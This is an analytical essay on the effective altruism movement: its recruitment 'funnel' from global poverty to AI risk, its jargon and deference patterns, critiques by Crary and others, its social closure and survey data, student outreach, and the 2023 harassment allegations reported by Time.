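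Many members also avoid meat or all animal products. Of the sacrifices effective altruists make, this is the closest to the dietary rules on Iannaccone's list. It is visible several times a day and makes dinner with other people slightly harder, but it is easy at events where all the food is vegan. However, members don't have to give up meat to belong, and vegans who have never heard of effective altruism make the same sacrifice.

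Moving to Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area for effective altruism work can resemble renunciation, since it means leaving old friends behind. But the movement's hubs are in or near large cities, and researchers on communes have generally considered city living less demanding because members can keep ordinary jobs and see outsiders whenever they like. Someone who moves to a farm with 18 other members has far fewer alternatives.

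It is hard to tell whether these costs make people more devoted or only screen out the less devoted. In the example with the hats, the group improved at first because the less keen people left, without anyone becoming keener. Someone who changes career to reduce the risk of a pandemic was presumably very committed already, and this selection effect could explain much of the devotion outsiders see in the movement's core. The group would have made its members more devoted only if the other half of the theory applies, in which life outside becomes less attractive after joining. Jobs and friendships within the movement could have that effect even if no one intended it.

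Iannaccone and Berman argue that outside subsidies attract free riders to a strict group unless it raises its demands. Their example is the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, which received growing support from the government and from Jews abroad over three decades. In that time, its men extended their religious studies by about ten years, and its women had two more children on average, while other Israeli Jews were having fewer. Large funders have subsidized effective altruism too, through grants, salaries and travel to conferences. If the argument is right, members should have become more interested in telling sincere people from those who came for the money, and a record of personal giving is one way to do that.

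### Gleiberman's funnel

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) discusses effective giving as a "hard-to-fake" signal, within a larger argument about what the giving is for. The phrase fits someone who has given for years better than someone who has only signed the pledge.

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without joining in. The analysis draws on 4,836 public documents, including 849 from the EA Forum and others from more than 233 organisations connected with the movement. Gleiberman concludes that EA has worked on two levels from the beginning. In books and magazines for the general public, it promoted giving to charities that help the world's poorest people. On its own forums, leaders and committed members were more concerned with existential risks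 (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future), above all AI. Gleiberman traces this agenda to transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped that technology would radically improve human beings.

On this account, vague phrases like "doing good" connect the two levels. A student who comes to a talk about malaria and finds the people there sensible and generous is then more willing to listen to them about superintelligence. Outreach therefore works like a funnel, in which many people enter and a few become members of the core. Gleiberman cites as evidence William MacAskill's 2012 remark that new effective altruists usually start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". The movement has also produced many guides on how to describe EA to different audiences.

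One reply is that most movements have a casual fringe and a committed centre. *Taking the Pledge* (1987), on Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), also describes commitment as a funnel, in which the group gradually asks for more as people invest more of themselves. Political parties and churches do much the same, and few people would join a group if they had to accept its full demands at the start.

This answers the complaint that involvement comes in degrees, but Gleiberman mainly objects that the aim changes along the way. A newcomer to AA knows that the aim is to stop drinking, and ten years later it still is. Someone who came to EA to prevent malaria and ends up working on AI has changed aims. That isn't necessarily wrong, since trying to find out how to help most should sometimes change people's minds. It would be wrong if recruiters had hidden where they hoped the newcomer would end up.

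All 4,836 documents were public, which helps the movement on that point. Since 2016, 80,000 Hours has openly ranked AI among the most pressing problems, and MacAskill and other leaders publicly complained that people wrongly took EA to be only about poverty. Gleiberman accepts that the agenda was never secret and describes it as "hidden in plain sight". That fairly describes how things might have looked to someone who had read one article about bednets and never opened the EA Forum. But documents can't show how many recruits were in that position, or how they felt when they learned more. Gleiberman chose not to interview members, expecting them to be less candid than they were online, so the evidence about people who went through the funnel comes mainly from what they and their recruiters posted.

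The pledge records fit a weak version of the argument better than a strong one. If the pledge regularly turned donors into longtermists, more of their money should have gone to longtermist causes, but only 11% of the pledge donations that GWWC sorted from 2020 to 2022 went to its category for creating a better future. The movement's core could reply that it wanted talented people more than their donations, and a recruitment funnel can work while keeping only one person in fifty. Since Gleiberman wrote, GWWC has become an independent organisation and begun signing up pledgers through outside partners, so a new pledger may hear very little about the movement. By late 2026, a newcomer is also quite likely to have heard of EA because of AI, which makes it difficult to use malaria work to hide the movement's interest in AI.

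### Where effective altruism fits the theory

Iannaccone and Berman expect a high-cost group to be exclusive, suspicious of other groups and critical of the society around it, and to penalise or expel members who fall short. They also expect its members to give a large share of their income to their own community. Ordinary pledgers fit almost none of these predictions. They can belong to any church or political party, GWWC sends them an email if they fall short, and most of their money goes to people outside the movement.

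The most involved members fit the description of a strict group better in some respects. They give up more and participate more, and some have put years into work that would be worth less elsewhere. They also criticize how most people in rich countries spend their money. But even they face no general rule about diet, dress or whom to marry. The movement has no membership list, so nobody can expel them from it, although an employer can dismiss them and conference organizers can turn them away.

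The theory is weakest at predicting who joins effective altruism. Strict groups should appeal most to people with low wages, little education or few other prospects, who give up the least by cutting themselves off. Effective altruism began among academics at Oxford and still recruits heavily at universities, from people who could do well almost anywhere. According to Iannaccone and Berman, such people usually prefer groups that ask less of them. Some effective altruists may care enough about the cause to accept a strict group anyway, but the simpler explanation is that the movement isn't very strict for most members.

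## Moral certainty, shared vocabulary and closed thinking

A movement can be easy to leave and still have a closed way of thinking, because the people who stay may listen mainly to one another. Critics who say this about effective altruism usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Members share one aim, to do as much good as possible.
2. They share a vocabulary and a method that make some considerations easy to raise and others hard.
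3. They defer to a few trusted thinkers.
4. They restate outside criticism in their own terms, or discount it.
5. So errors in the framework they share tend to persist.

Most of this is also true of physicists, who share aims and jargon, trust eminent colleagues and ignore most letters from strangers who claim to have refuted Einstein. Physicists still find their mistakes, because experiments can show when a theory is wrong. Effective altruists get similar corrections in global health but far fewer about the risks of AI, and no experiment can settle whether different kinds of good belong on a single scale. The argument should worry them most when it applies to beliefs like these, which are hard or impossible to test.

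### Do members share one aim?

Helen Toner, an early member who later worked on AI policy, denied that the movement has a fixed set of beliefs. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (Toner, 2014), she wrote that EA is a question, unlike feminism and secularism, which are answers to questions. The question is: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" On this view, the movement's favourite causes are best guesses, and members should invite anyone who disagrees to persuade them. She also advised against the label "effective altruist" because it sounds like a boast about being selfless and successful.

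One reader replied that the question comes with a method, which includes treating everyone as roughly equal in importance, comparing all the options with an open mind and relying on evidence. Toner agreed, and said she would add these points if she rewrote the post. That is a large concession, because someone who thinks their own country should come first can't accept the method.

James Fodor, who has written several critiques of the movement, answered in 2019 that EA is an ideology as well as a question. In *Is EA an Ideology?* (2023), an episode of the podcast Critiques of EA, he explains that members favour certain questions, framings and theories, so they may overlook other ways of doing good. He seems to be right. "How can I best serve God?" is also a question, and believers answer it in many ways, but it assumes that God exists, just as Toner's question assumes that people can compare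 goods and should want more of them. Still, Toner was partly describing how she wanted members to think, and they can aspire to that without always managing it. *Learning from non EAs who seek to do good* draws on a year of close contact and concludes that EA was largely an ideology, but that many members wished it were a question.

Members agree about ethics more than philosophers do. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who became one of the movement's best-known internal critics, pointed out in 2020 that 81% of effective altruists in a 2019 survey leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. About 23% of philosophers did. There is probably a strong selection effect, since consequentialists have more reason to join. Even so, a group that mostly attracts consequentialists will have too few people who notice what consequentialists miss.

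In practice the shared aim may also be narrower than "the most good". In *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice*, a member describes asking others how to give effectively to support abortion rights in America. The question caused a row, while one with the same structure about something most members valued did not. *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, written anonymously by a group of members, complains about the term "value-aligned", which effective altruists often use for people they would like to work with. The term sounds as if it means sharing the goal of doing good, but the group thinks it usually means accepting a whole package of views.

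### The movement's words

Five other terms come up constantly.

| Term | Meaning | Nearest plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action | "Would it have happened anyway?" |
| Cause area | A broad problem to work on, such as global health or animal welfare | "A cause" |
| Expected value | The average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is | "A good bet" |
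| Updating | Changing how confident one is because of new evidence | "Changing your mind" |
| Value drift | A gradual change in a person's values, usually away from altruism | "Caring less", or "caring about other things" |

Some of these terms are more precise than plain English. A surgeon who takes a hospital job may save hundreds of lives, but if an equally good surgeon would otherwise have taken it, the counterfactual impact is close to zero. Whitfield applied the same idea to the movement itself, estimating that GWWC caused only about a third of pledge donations.

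Expected value is useful for comparing a safe option with a long shot. Suppose that $5,000 spent on bednets will almost certainly save one life, and that the same money spent elsewhere has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 50,000 people. The long shot looks better because its expected value is five lives (50,000 divided by 10,000). If the real chance is 1 in 100,000, its expected value is half a life and bednets are the better choice. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and a precise-looking answer can hide that uncertainty.

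"Updating" comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities. Someone who gives a programme a 20% chance of working has odds of 1 to 4. If a trial then produces a result that is four times as likely when the programme works as when it doesn't, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. But people who say in conversation that they have "updated" have rarely done any arithmetic. They mean that they have changed their minds, and they use the jargon mostly to show what sort of person they are.

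That suggests a simple test, which is to swap in the plain phrase and see if anything is missing. "Expected value" usually passes. "Cause area" mostly doesn't, and "value drift" does worse than that, because the plain phrases reveal a judgement that the jargon conceals. A member who loses faith in deworming has updated, while one who loses faith in effective altruism may find that friends put it down to value drift. The first is something a rational person does, and the second sounds like a fault in a machine. (Some people who drift would agree. A person who gave a tenth at 22 and spends it all on a boat at 40 might be a bit ashamed.)

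Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) found in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that words can also shift the boundaries of a whole field. This is probably the largest qualitative study relevant to how effective altruists think. It combines three originally separate projects, on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety, and draws on 217 interviews as well as documents and observation. Many of the interviewees were scientists, officials or entrepreneurs rather than effective altruists, so the study is also a good source on how people who deal with the movement see it.

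Global health specialists coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s for illnesses such as leprosy and dengue, which got much less attention than malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. In a 2015 analysis, Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted those three as neglected too, arguing that even malaria was short of money. His usage makes sense for a donor deciding where the next dollar will help most, but the specialists had created the category to win attention for diseases other than malaria. Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked in global health.

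### What the method makes hard to say

In *Doing One's Part*, Wibisono describes volunteering in a London kitchen that feeds homeless people, where one volunteer put cinnamon in the stew because her family makes it that way. Wibisono likes effective altruism's rigour, but thinks that care of this kind "does not always aggregate neatly". Someone at an effective altruism meeting would be free to mention the cinnamon, but it would be hard to know how to weigh it in a discussion of lives saved per dollar.

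An effective altruist could reply that kindness also counts, but for less than a life. The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (Crary, 2021) that the method itself shuts out some moral criticism, and that counting more things won't fix this.

Crary begins with the idea that effective altruists try to judge from a detached position, sometimes called "the point of view of the universe". She contrasts this with a tradition associated with Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, philosophers at Oxford during and after the Second World War. In this tradition, values are real, but people need a trained sensitivity to see them. Someone with no feel for humiliation, for example, might watch one person humiliate another and notice only a conversation. If that is right, people who set their sensitivities aside to be neutral become worse at seeing what matters.

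Crary also denies that there is such a thing as "the most good". She holds that acting rightly means responding justly to the situation, which sometimes calls for helping people and sometimes for other things, such as giving them what they are owed. Suppose an employer owes workers $5,000 in back wages but could save a life by sending the money to a malaria charity instead. Crary would say that the employer should pay the workers, and that it is a mistake to call this morally worse than saving a life.

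She thinks the method does most damage when effective altruists assess political movements, which try to change a society's values and so have effects that nobody can measure from a neutral position. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist standards. Eight of the nine organisations with its top two ratings in 2019 worked mainly on farmed animals, and six of those eight sought better conditions within industrial farming rather than an end to it. Crary (2024) said more bluntly in *Open to Debate* that what effective altruists call reason and evidence is "a highly technical program" and not what most people mean by those words.

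In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) replies to Crary and her co-editors by name. He points out that effective altruists spend a lot on preventing human extinction, which is at least as hard to measure as the effects of racism. He argues that if a preference for measurable results does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has a reason to correct for it. He also argues that evidence doesn't have to come from trials. Someone who thinks civil rights activism has vastly improved society can cite that history in favour of similar activism now. In his view, if the evidence as a whole suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than the alternatives, EA's principles support it, and if it doesn't, critics have no grounds for preferring systemic change.

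This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists can't take politics into account. It is weaker against Crary's deeper objection, because the dilemma depends on the premise that activism is worthwhile only if it is a good bet, which she denies. Chappell also replies that people can meet their special obligations first and then do the most good with what is left. So he could agree that the employer should pay the workers, and in that case, at least, he and Crary would disagree only about how to describe the choice.

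Crary's view has a problem. If only people with the right sensitivity can see what matters, they can dismiss anyone who disagrees as morally blind, and it isn't clear how they would find out they were wrong. An outsider can at least check numbers. But she has identified an assumption that members rarely examine. Taillandier and colleagues noticed the same thing in the work on lab-grown meat, where effective altruists freely admitted that their estimates were speculative but did not question the framework they used them in. One donor they interviewed said the movement's larger expected values "are kind of like magic numbers".

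### Whom do members trust?

Cremer thought, from her experience between 2015 and 2020, that effective altruists trusted one another more than they trusted academic experts, and trusted a handful of leaders most of all. She said they prized intelligence so highly that they hesitated to question a leader, in case they had failed to understand. As evidence, she cited gushing questions that members had asked William MacAskill online. A reader objected that people normally say nice things on such occasions, and the questions do seem fairly harmless. Cremer presented the rest as impressions and asked for someone to collect data.

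Linda Kinstler, who called the movement a "kind of church", came to a similar view as an outsider. In her 2022 article for *The Economist*, she described the movement as having become more centralised. Some members agreed with her. In *The Economist has EA broken bad*, a discussion of the article, one participant thought the movement gave too much weight to its leaders' opinions but was also too decentralised for anyone to coordinate a change. Both could be true, because a few people can have most of the prestige without anyone being responsible for the culture.

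Dan Artus studied ordinary members for a dissertation, attending the London group's events and interviewing people there. *Radical consequence and heretical knots* (Artus, 2018) examines how they used data to make moral decisions. A member he calls Claire relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she ever could. That is sensible, and most people rely on their doctor in the same way. Another member described giving to a local charity as a guilty pleasure, comparable to buying an ice cream. Artus rejected the common charge that effective altruists don't see people. He thought they cared deeply, but often let themselves feel it only after working out where they could help most.

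A volunteer whom Artus calls Sarah left the group because she disliked what she saw as its elitism and didn't want to become the person it seemed to want her to be. On the EA Forum, where Griffes (2019) shared the dissertation, one reader doubted that Artus had captured much of the London community but recognised this kind of departure. Nobody silenced Sarah, but when people like her leave quietly, those who remain agree with one another a little more, and may take that as a sign that they are right.

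Studies that follow people from before they join would help account for selection effects. Sarah Paust, an anthropologist at UCLA, is drawing on research about religious conversion to study how people in the United States and the Netherlands are "(re)made into effective altruists". She has set out her research questions but has not yet reported findings.

Interviews by Taillandier and colleagues suggest that members' deference to leaders such as MacAskill and Toby Ord has limits. A researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders who had turned to existential risks and a community that hadn't entirely followed.

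Deference does harm when people forget that they are deferring. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a person who reads the same headline in many copies of a newspaper and grows more confident with each one. Likewise, a hundred effective altruists who all took their estimate of AI risk from one book provide only one estimate. Nguyen also describes someone who loves the Paleo diet and chooses trusted friends because they love it too. Even if the friends formed their opinions independently, their agreement should count for little because they were chosen for it. Agreement among staff is similarly weak evidence at an organisation that hires only value-aligned people.

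### Bubble or echo chamber?

Nguyen's main point is that people confuse epistemic bubbles with echo chambers. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear relevant outside voices, often by accident, because they get their news from friends who resemble them. Search engines and social media create one kind, the "filter bubble". Members of an echo chamber do hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. They give insiders extra credibility and outsiders less, and to belong, a person has to accept beliefs that justify the difference. Nguyen's example is the audience of the American talk radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media as corrupt and gave his listeners a private language that set them apart.

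The difference matters because anyone can burst a bubble by supplying the missing information, but the same information may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expected their enemies to say such things.

In global health, effective altruists rely on trials that academics run and change their figures when outsiders find mistakes, so they don't fit the description of an echo chamber. In 2012, Giving What We Can revised its 2009 estimate for deworming after errors were found in the outside research behind it and a review suggested the treatment did less than people had thought.

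AI is a harder case. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend a grant to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He knew little about the subject, and few of the people he thought should know more endorsed the group. Some years later he changed his mind. He had come to think that no academic field specialized in the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's own staff. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI about $14 million.

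So Karnofsky no longer regarded as experts the people whose silence he had held against MIRI. Taillandier and colleagues see this as part of a wider effort by effective altruists to redraw the boundaries of expertise. It would also worry Nguyen, because people who decide that no outsider is qualified can no longer learn from outsiders that they are wrong. Yet Karnofsky had a point, since few AI researchers had studied the risk of extinction. He was also early in thinking the subject important, though that doesn't vindicate MIRI's particular ideas about it. By 2023 the British government had set up its own AI safety taskforce.

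The same researchers heard complaints from people in the lab-grown meat business. One scientist was uncomfortable with the "dogmatic thinking" in EA, though grateful for the money, and a start-up founder said effective altruists were forming companies without any qualifications. But the movement's evaluators did question the charities it supports. When the Good Food Institute, one of those charities, predicted that lab-grown meat would be competitive in about a decade, Animal Charity Evaluators thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic.

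By Nguyen's definitions, EA looks more like a leaky epistemic bubble than an echo chamber. Its members read *The Economist* and argue about its coverage of them, and most of their technical terms come from economics and statistics, where outsiders already use them. The risk of an echo chamber is greatest in subjects where members consider themselves the experts.

### Restating criticism and discounting it

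Effective altruists often answer critics by translating the objection into their own terms. Mark Goldring, then head of Oxfam GB, once said that a charity shouldn't fund schooling only where it is cheap, because that would abandon children in countries like South Sudan. Chappell replies that if the same money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out whatever Goldring thought a charity owes to people who are hard to reach, and it answers him only if the number of children is all that matters. Chappell does defend that assumption, arguing that individuals matter and groups don't, so he hasn't simply missed the objection.

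Chappell is more openly dismissive in a footnote, where he says of people who would abolish capitalism, or who take their economics from eco-feminists, "I don't even know where to begin". Many economists would feel the same, but Crary recommends eco-feminists among other thinkers, so he is declining to discuss part of what she thinks the movement has missed.

The moral stakes can also make criticism look dangerous. Chappell calculates that a critic who talks one person out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities is responsible for about ten deaths a year, assuming it costs $5,000 to save a life. He concludes that the movement's political opponents have very likely caused the deaths of many children. The calculation is correct if the donor would have given the money and now gives none. But a member who thinks this way has a strong reason to keep quiet about any doubt that might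 put donors off, even a justified one. Chappell himself thinks people should judge arguments on their merits, and he welcomes criticism of the movement's current priorities.

### Cremer and Kemp's paper

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the main approaches to studying existential risk, several of them developed by people close to EA, were "not yet fit for purpose" and might increase the danger. They showed drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected disagreement.

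Cremer and Kemp said that some reviewers were exemplary and improved the paper. They said others accused them of bad intentions or tried to stop them publishing, largely for fear that funders would take offence. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether that fear was justified. They said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that reviewers who identified more strongly with EA tended to react worse. They also said that EA members thanked them privately for saying things those members would not have dared to say.

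This is one side's account of a dispute, but it is specific, and the two put their names to it. Within days, MacAskill responded that it pained him to hear what had happened and offered to help fund critical work on the movement's ideas.

It is unclear how typical this case was. A researcher at one of the movement's main organisations later asked what other serious critics had suffered for speaking up. The anonymous members who wrote about value-alignment answered that there would be few examples, because frightened people don't publish. That could well be true, but a lack of examples is equally consistent with critics rarely suffering for speaking up. An anonymous survey asking members whether they had ever withheld a criticism, and why, would be much more useful than more anecdotes.

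### Does criticism change decisions?

Effective altruists ask for criticism. In 2022 they held a contest with $120,000 in prizes for the best critiques of their movement, and members also liked a critique of the contest itself. *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* says good-faith critiques tend to get "a very positive reception" on the EA Forum. The votes there mostly support this. Among the later posts that link to Toner's essay, "Leaning into EA Disillusionment" has the most points, with 435. Fodor's reply has 178, and a May 2026 post that disagrees with how the Centre for Effective Altruism looks after the movement has 324. "Structural Flaws in the EA Movement" got only 10, so a critical title doesn't guarantee a high score. GiveWell and the Centre also publish lists of their own mistakes, which few charities do.

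People can applaud a criticism and then carry on as before, so what they do next is a better guide. Decisions about particular programmes do change. Besides withdrawing its support from No Lean Season, GiveWell removed the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a leading deworming charity, from its top recommendations in 2022. It had first listed the charity more than ten years earlier, and the effective altruists who gave to it had treated it, in one donor's words, as "a safe bet".

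Unusually, the movement has also changed its main priorities, with many of its organisations shifting from global poverty towards AI during the 2010s. This is good evidence that members can revise their conclusions. It is weaker evidence that they listen to outsiders, who mostly thought the change was a mistake. If Gleiberman is right about the movement's core, some leaders had held the beliefs behind the change all along.

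Criticism of how the movement runs itself has had less effect. Cremer proposed protecting whistle-blowers, making grant decisions more openly, giving ordinary members more say over funding and no longer glorifying individual thinkers. *How democratic is effective altruism really* recounts that she took her ideas to MacAskill. After Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022, *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* expressed surprise that members had said so little in public about adopting these reforms, since some, like protecting whistle-blowers, seemed obviously worth doing. When Griffes (2023) shared Cremer's article "How effective altruists ignored risk" on the Forum, a reader who found many of its concerns legitimate hoped that members could "actually act rather than just talk about it".

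Power has spread out a little since then, as Giving What We Can is now independent of the Centre, but its independence doesn't give members a vote. More democratic funding could be slow and might pay for worse projects, which is a reason for caution. But the people who would have to approve such a reform would also lose influence by it. A funder that hands its grants over to members gives up control of them, whereas GiveWell loses no influence when it corrects an estimate for deworming.

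## Shared work, money, homes and friendships

Criticising a funder is awkward, and more so if the person who decides on the grant is also a housemate or former partner. Critics think such overlaps are common in effective altruism. Sociologists call a network closed when the people in it also deal with one another. Here, "social closure" means a strong form of this, in which the same people are one another's colleagues, funders, housemates, friends and partners.

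In 1988 the sociologist James Coleman used New York's wholesale diamond trade to explain why closure can be useful. Merchants let one another take away bags of valuable stones to inspect in private, with no insurance against theft. They lived in the same part of Brooklyn, married into one another's families and went to the same synagogues, so a merchant who swapped a good stone for a poor one would have lost ties to family, synagogue and neighbours as well as a customer.

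The same ties make complaining riskier. Someone who reports a colleague for misconduct normally risks trouble at work. If the colleague is also their landlord and a friend of whoever funds their partner's job, they could also lose their home and their partner's income.

People in closed networks also hear less new information. In 1973 Mark Granovetter published a study of people who had found a new job through a contact, and only about 17% of them saw that contact often. Close friends tend to know the same things, while acquaintances move in other circles and hear of other jobs. A grantmaker whose friends all work on AI safety will hear plenty about AI safety, but probably little beyond what those friends already believe.

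A year later Lewis Coser described "greedy institutions", which seek a person's undivided loyalty and try to weaken any rival claim on it. His examples included the Jesuits and live-in servants. Such institutions don't need physical walls because they rely mostly on willing compliance. Effective altruism has no rule against outside friends or interests, but a person who gets a job, a room and a social life from the same few hundred people may have little time for anyone else.

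### What the surveys can and can't tell us

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of the movement, regularly surveys effective altruists. Its 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. About 29% came through an email to earlier respondents, 19% through 80,000 Hours and 15% through Scott Alexander's blog. Local organisers also helped recruit respondents. In the comments on *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), one asked how long the survey would stay open, to plan how to get group members to fill it in.

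The sample is self-selected, and nobody can properly correct for that because nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement. We can guess whether each figure is too high or too low. The table uses earlier surveys for questions missing from the 2024 survey.

| Subject | Result | Probable bias |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Median of 31, up from 25 in 2014 | Too young, if older people who only donate skip the survey |
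| Gender | 69% men, 26% women | Perhaps too male, since men are likelier to come through Alexander's blog |
| Education | Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one in the world's top 25 | Too high, if groups at famous universities promote the survey more |
| Religion | 86% non-religious, agnostic or atheist in an earlier survey | Too high, if religious donors mostly give through their own groups |
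| Friends in the movement | In 2019, the commonest number of people a respondent would ask for a favour was zero | Still too many friends, because well-connected members are likelier to respond |
| Satisfaction | 7.1 out of 10 | Too high, because unhappy people leave |
| Reasons for leaving | In 2019, mainly lost interest and bad experiences with other members | Unclear, because people who stayed were answering about people they knew |

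The last two rows matter most for insularity, but they are the least reliable. About 86% of respondents in 2024 thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but people who had already left weren't there to answer. *FTX community response survey results* reports that 3,567 people completed the 2022 survey. The 2024 total was about 40% lower. Of the 2022 respondents whom Rethink Priorities could have recognised in the 2024 data, roughly three-quarters did not reappear. Presumably some had left the movement and others just didn't want to fill in another survey.

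In the 2019 survey, respondents who knew someone who had drifted away from effective altruism gave lack of interest as a reason in 31% of cases, bad experiences with other effective altruists in 30%, and a lack of friends interested in the movement in 25%. *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community* (Gottfried, 2026) finds that American adults who have left one most often did so because they lost interest. The two surveys asked different questions of very different people, so the comparison is loose. But if bad experiences with other members are about as common a reason for leaving effective altruism as lack of interest, relationships matter a good deal in the movement.

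In a smaller survey of 398 people in the winter of 2023–24, about 39% said they had become less engaged with the movement over the past year and 29% more engaged. Of the 304 who explained what they were dissatisfied with, 22% named the movement's choice of causes as a very important factor, 20% its leadership, 19% its record on diversity and inclusion, and 18% scandals.

### A few hundred people and many thousands

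The survey averages conceal large differences by level of engagement. In 2019, about 61% of the most engaged respondents, such as staff at EA organisations and leaders of local groups, had more than ten people in the movement they would be comfortable asking for a favour, compared with under 2% of those who were moderately engaged or less. The gap is too large to be explained by the question's wording, although being comfortable asking someone for a favour isn't quite the same as friendship.

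The 2024 results were similar. About a third of highly engaged respondents had made a valuable new connection at an EA Global conference in the past year, compared with 2% of the less engaged. More than half of the less engaged hadn't made one anywhere in the movement. The less engaged were also much more likely than the highly engaged to do good mainly by giving money (38% compared with 17%), while 42% of the highly engaged worked full-time on a cause they considered important.

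So insularity is mostly found in the professional core. Its members work at the movement's organisations in Oxford, London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often in shared offices, and some live in group houses. This core is small. *The “effective altruism” movement is louder than it is large* (2025) puts the whole active movement at no more than 10,000 people, fewer than have signed the 10% Pledge. The group that coordinates the movement is smaller still. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, a survey of people at a meeting for leaders of the movement's central organisations, had 25 respondents.

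A pledger in Lyon or Perth who gives by standing order may have no landlord, employer or former partner in effective altruism. Even the survey provides little information about such people. Judging by its averages, somewhat more than half of its respondents were highly engaged, but not everyone on Giving What We Can's list can be.

### Recruiting students

Student groups draw some people further into the community. Only about 8% of respondents in 2024 had first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group. But 41% of the highly engaged said a group had been important in getting them involved, compared with 19% of the less engaged.

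These groups can be fragile. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the University of Pennsylvania and joined its effective altruism group's Slack, he found nobody there. By 2024 the organisers had all graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety, according to *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a student report from Penn in 34th Street Magazine. Hassan revived the club and became its president. At its first general meeting, he explained that training one guide dog cost about $40,000, while surgery for trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, cost under $20.

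He said openly that he wanted the club to persuade others to donate a tenth of their income, because that would multiply the good he does by donating a tenth of his own. He also hoped the club would be fun. When he asked for advice on the EA Forum, one commenter looked forward to "value-aligned, high-agency kids".

The same report describes much better-funded recruitment of younger students. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants and offered them scholarships of up to $50,000. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving backed the program. Evan Osgood, one of the fellows, flew from Cincinnati to Berkeley for 12 days of classes and games in a former sorority house, where he heard AI researchers explain why their work worried them. He left convinced that the problem was serious and now studies AI security at Penn. He also works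 for a charity that helps Ukrainian refugees escape, so he evidently kept other commitments.

Samuel Ratnam, another Atlas fellow, is a clearer example of growing insularity. He took part in a second programme, Non-Trivial, whose worksheets he says "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and later returned to help run it. He now does AI safety research and lives in an AI safety group house. His school-age summers, work and home have all reinforced his belief, and he would have to disappoint a lot of friends to give it up. The belief may be correct, and he may be very happy with his life.

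Other students dislike being part of a recruitment funnel. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's group, received grants and mentors from the Centre for Effective Altruism and found some of the mentors "proselytize-y". She quit because of "how instrumental I felt". *Community builders should focus more on supporting friendships within their group* discusses the same complaint from the organizers' side. It says that some newcomers feel like a resource when members urge them to change careers, and suggests that real friendship would help. It probably would, but it would also tie people's social lives more closely to their choice of job.

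The movement's leaders recognize part of the problem. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, they strongly agreed that top universities should have separate groups for effective altruism and AI, and that most outreach about AI should not assume the movement's ideas. This separation should let students work on AI without joining a moral community. It should also make it harder to recruit people to fight malaria and later move them on to AI, a practice that worried Gleiberman.

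Campuses matter less than they used to. Undergraduates fell from 18% of survey respondents in 2020 to 9% in 2024, and recent joiners were about 28 on average when they first got involved. But outreach as a whole is growing again. Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* that the Centre engaged 25% more people in its programmes in 2025.

Hassan told the magazine that many people in the movement have mental health problems because they think the world may end soon and nobody around them agrees. In the 2024 survey, 14% of respondents said effective altruism had made their mental health worse, and 37% said it had made it better. Highly engaged members were more likely to report either effect. This sample can't settle the question, because the people the movement hurt most are the most likely to have left it.

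### The harassment allegations

In February 2023, *Time* magazine published accounts from seven women of sexual harassment, coercion or assault within the movement. Harrington (2023), writing for the magazine UnHerd, retells several of them. One woman felt pressured to join a group of people in overlapping sexual relationships because others treated her preference for monogamy as irrational. Another told *Time* that members of the community considered themselves more rational than outsiders, and therefore better.

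In the clearest example of overlapping ties, a man whose role included steering promising graduates towards jobs in the movement arranged for a woman to fly to Britain for an interview. She found that she would be staying at his house, not a hotel. She said that when she arrived, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. He was her host and could affect her career, so she would have risked a lot by objecting.

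The man later identified himself and resigned as a trustee of Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre's community health team, which handles complaints, had known about the episode before the article appeared. Because he was a trustee of the charity they worked for, the team's staff were in effect responsible for a complaint about one of their own bosses. Any small charity could have this kind of oversight failure, and an independent complaints procedure would have fixed it without changing anyone's living arrangements.

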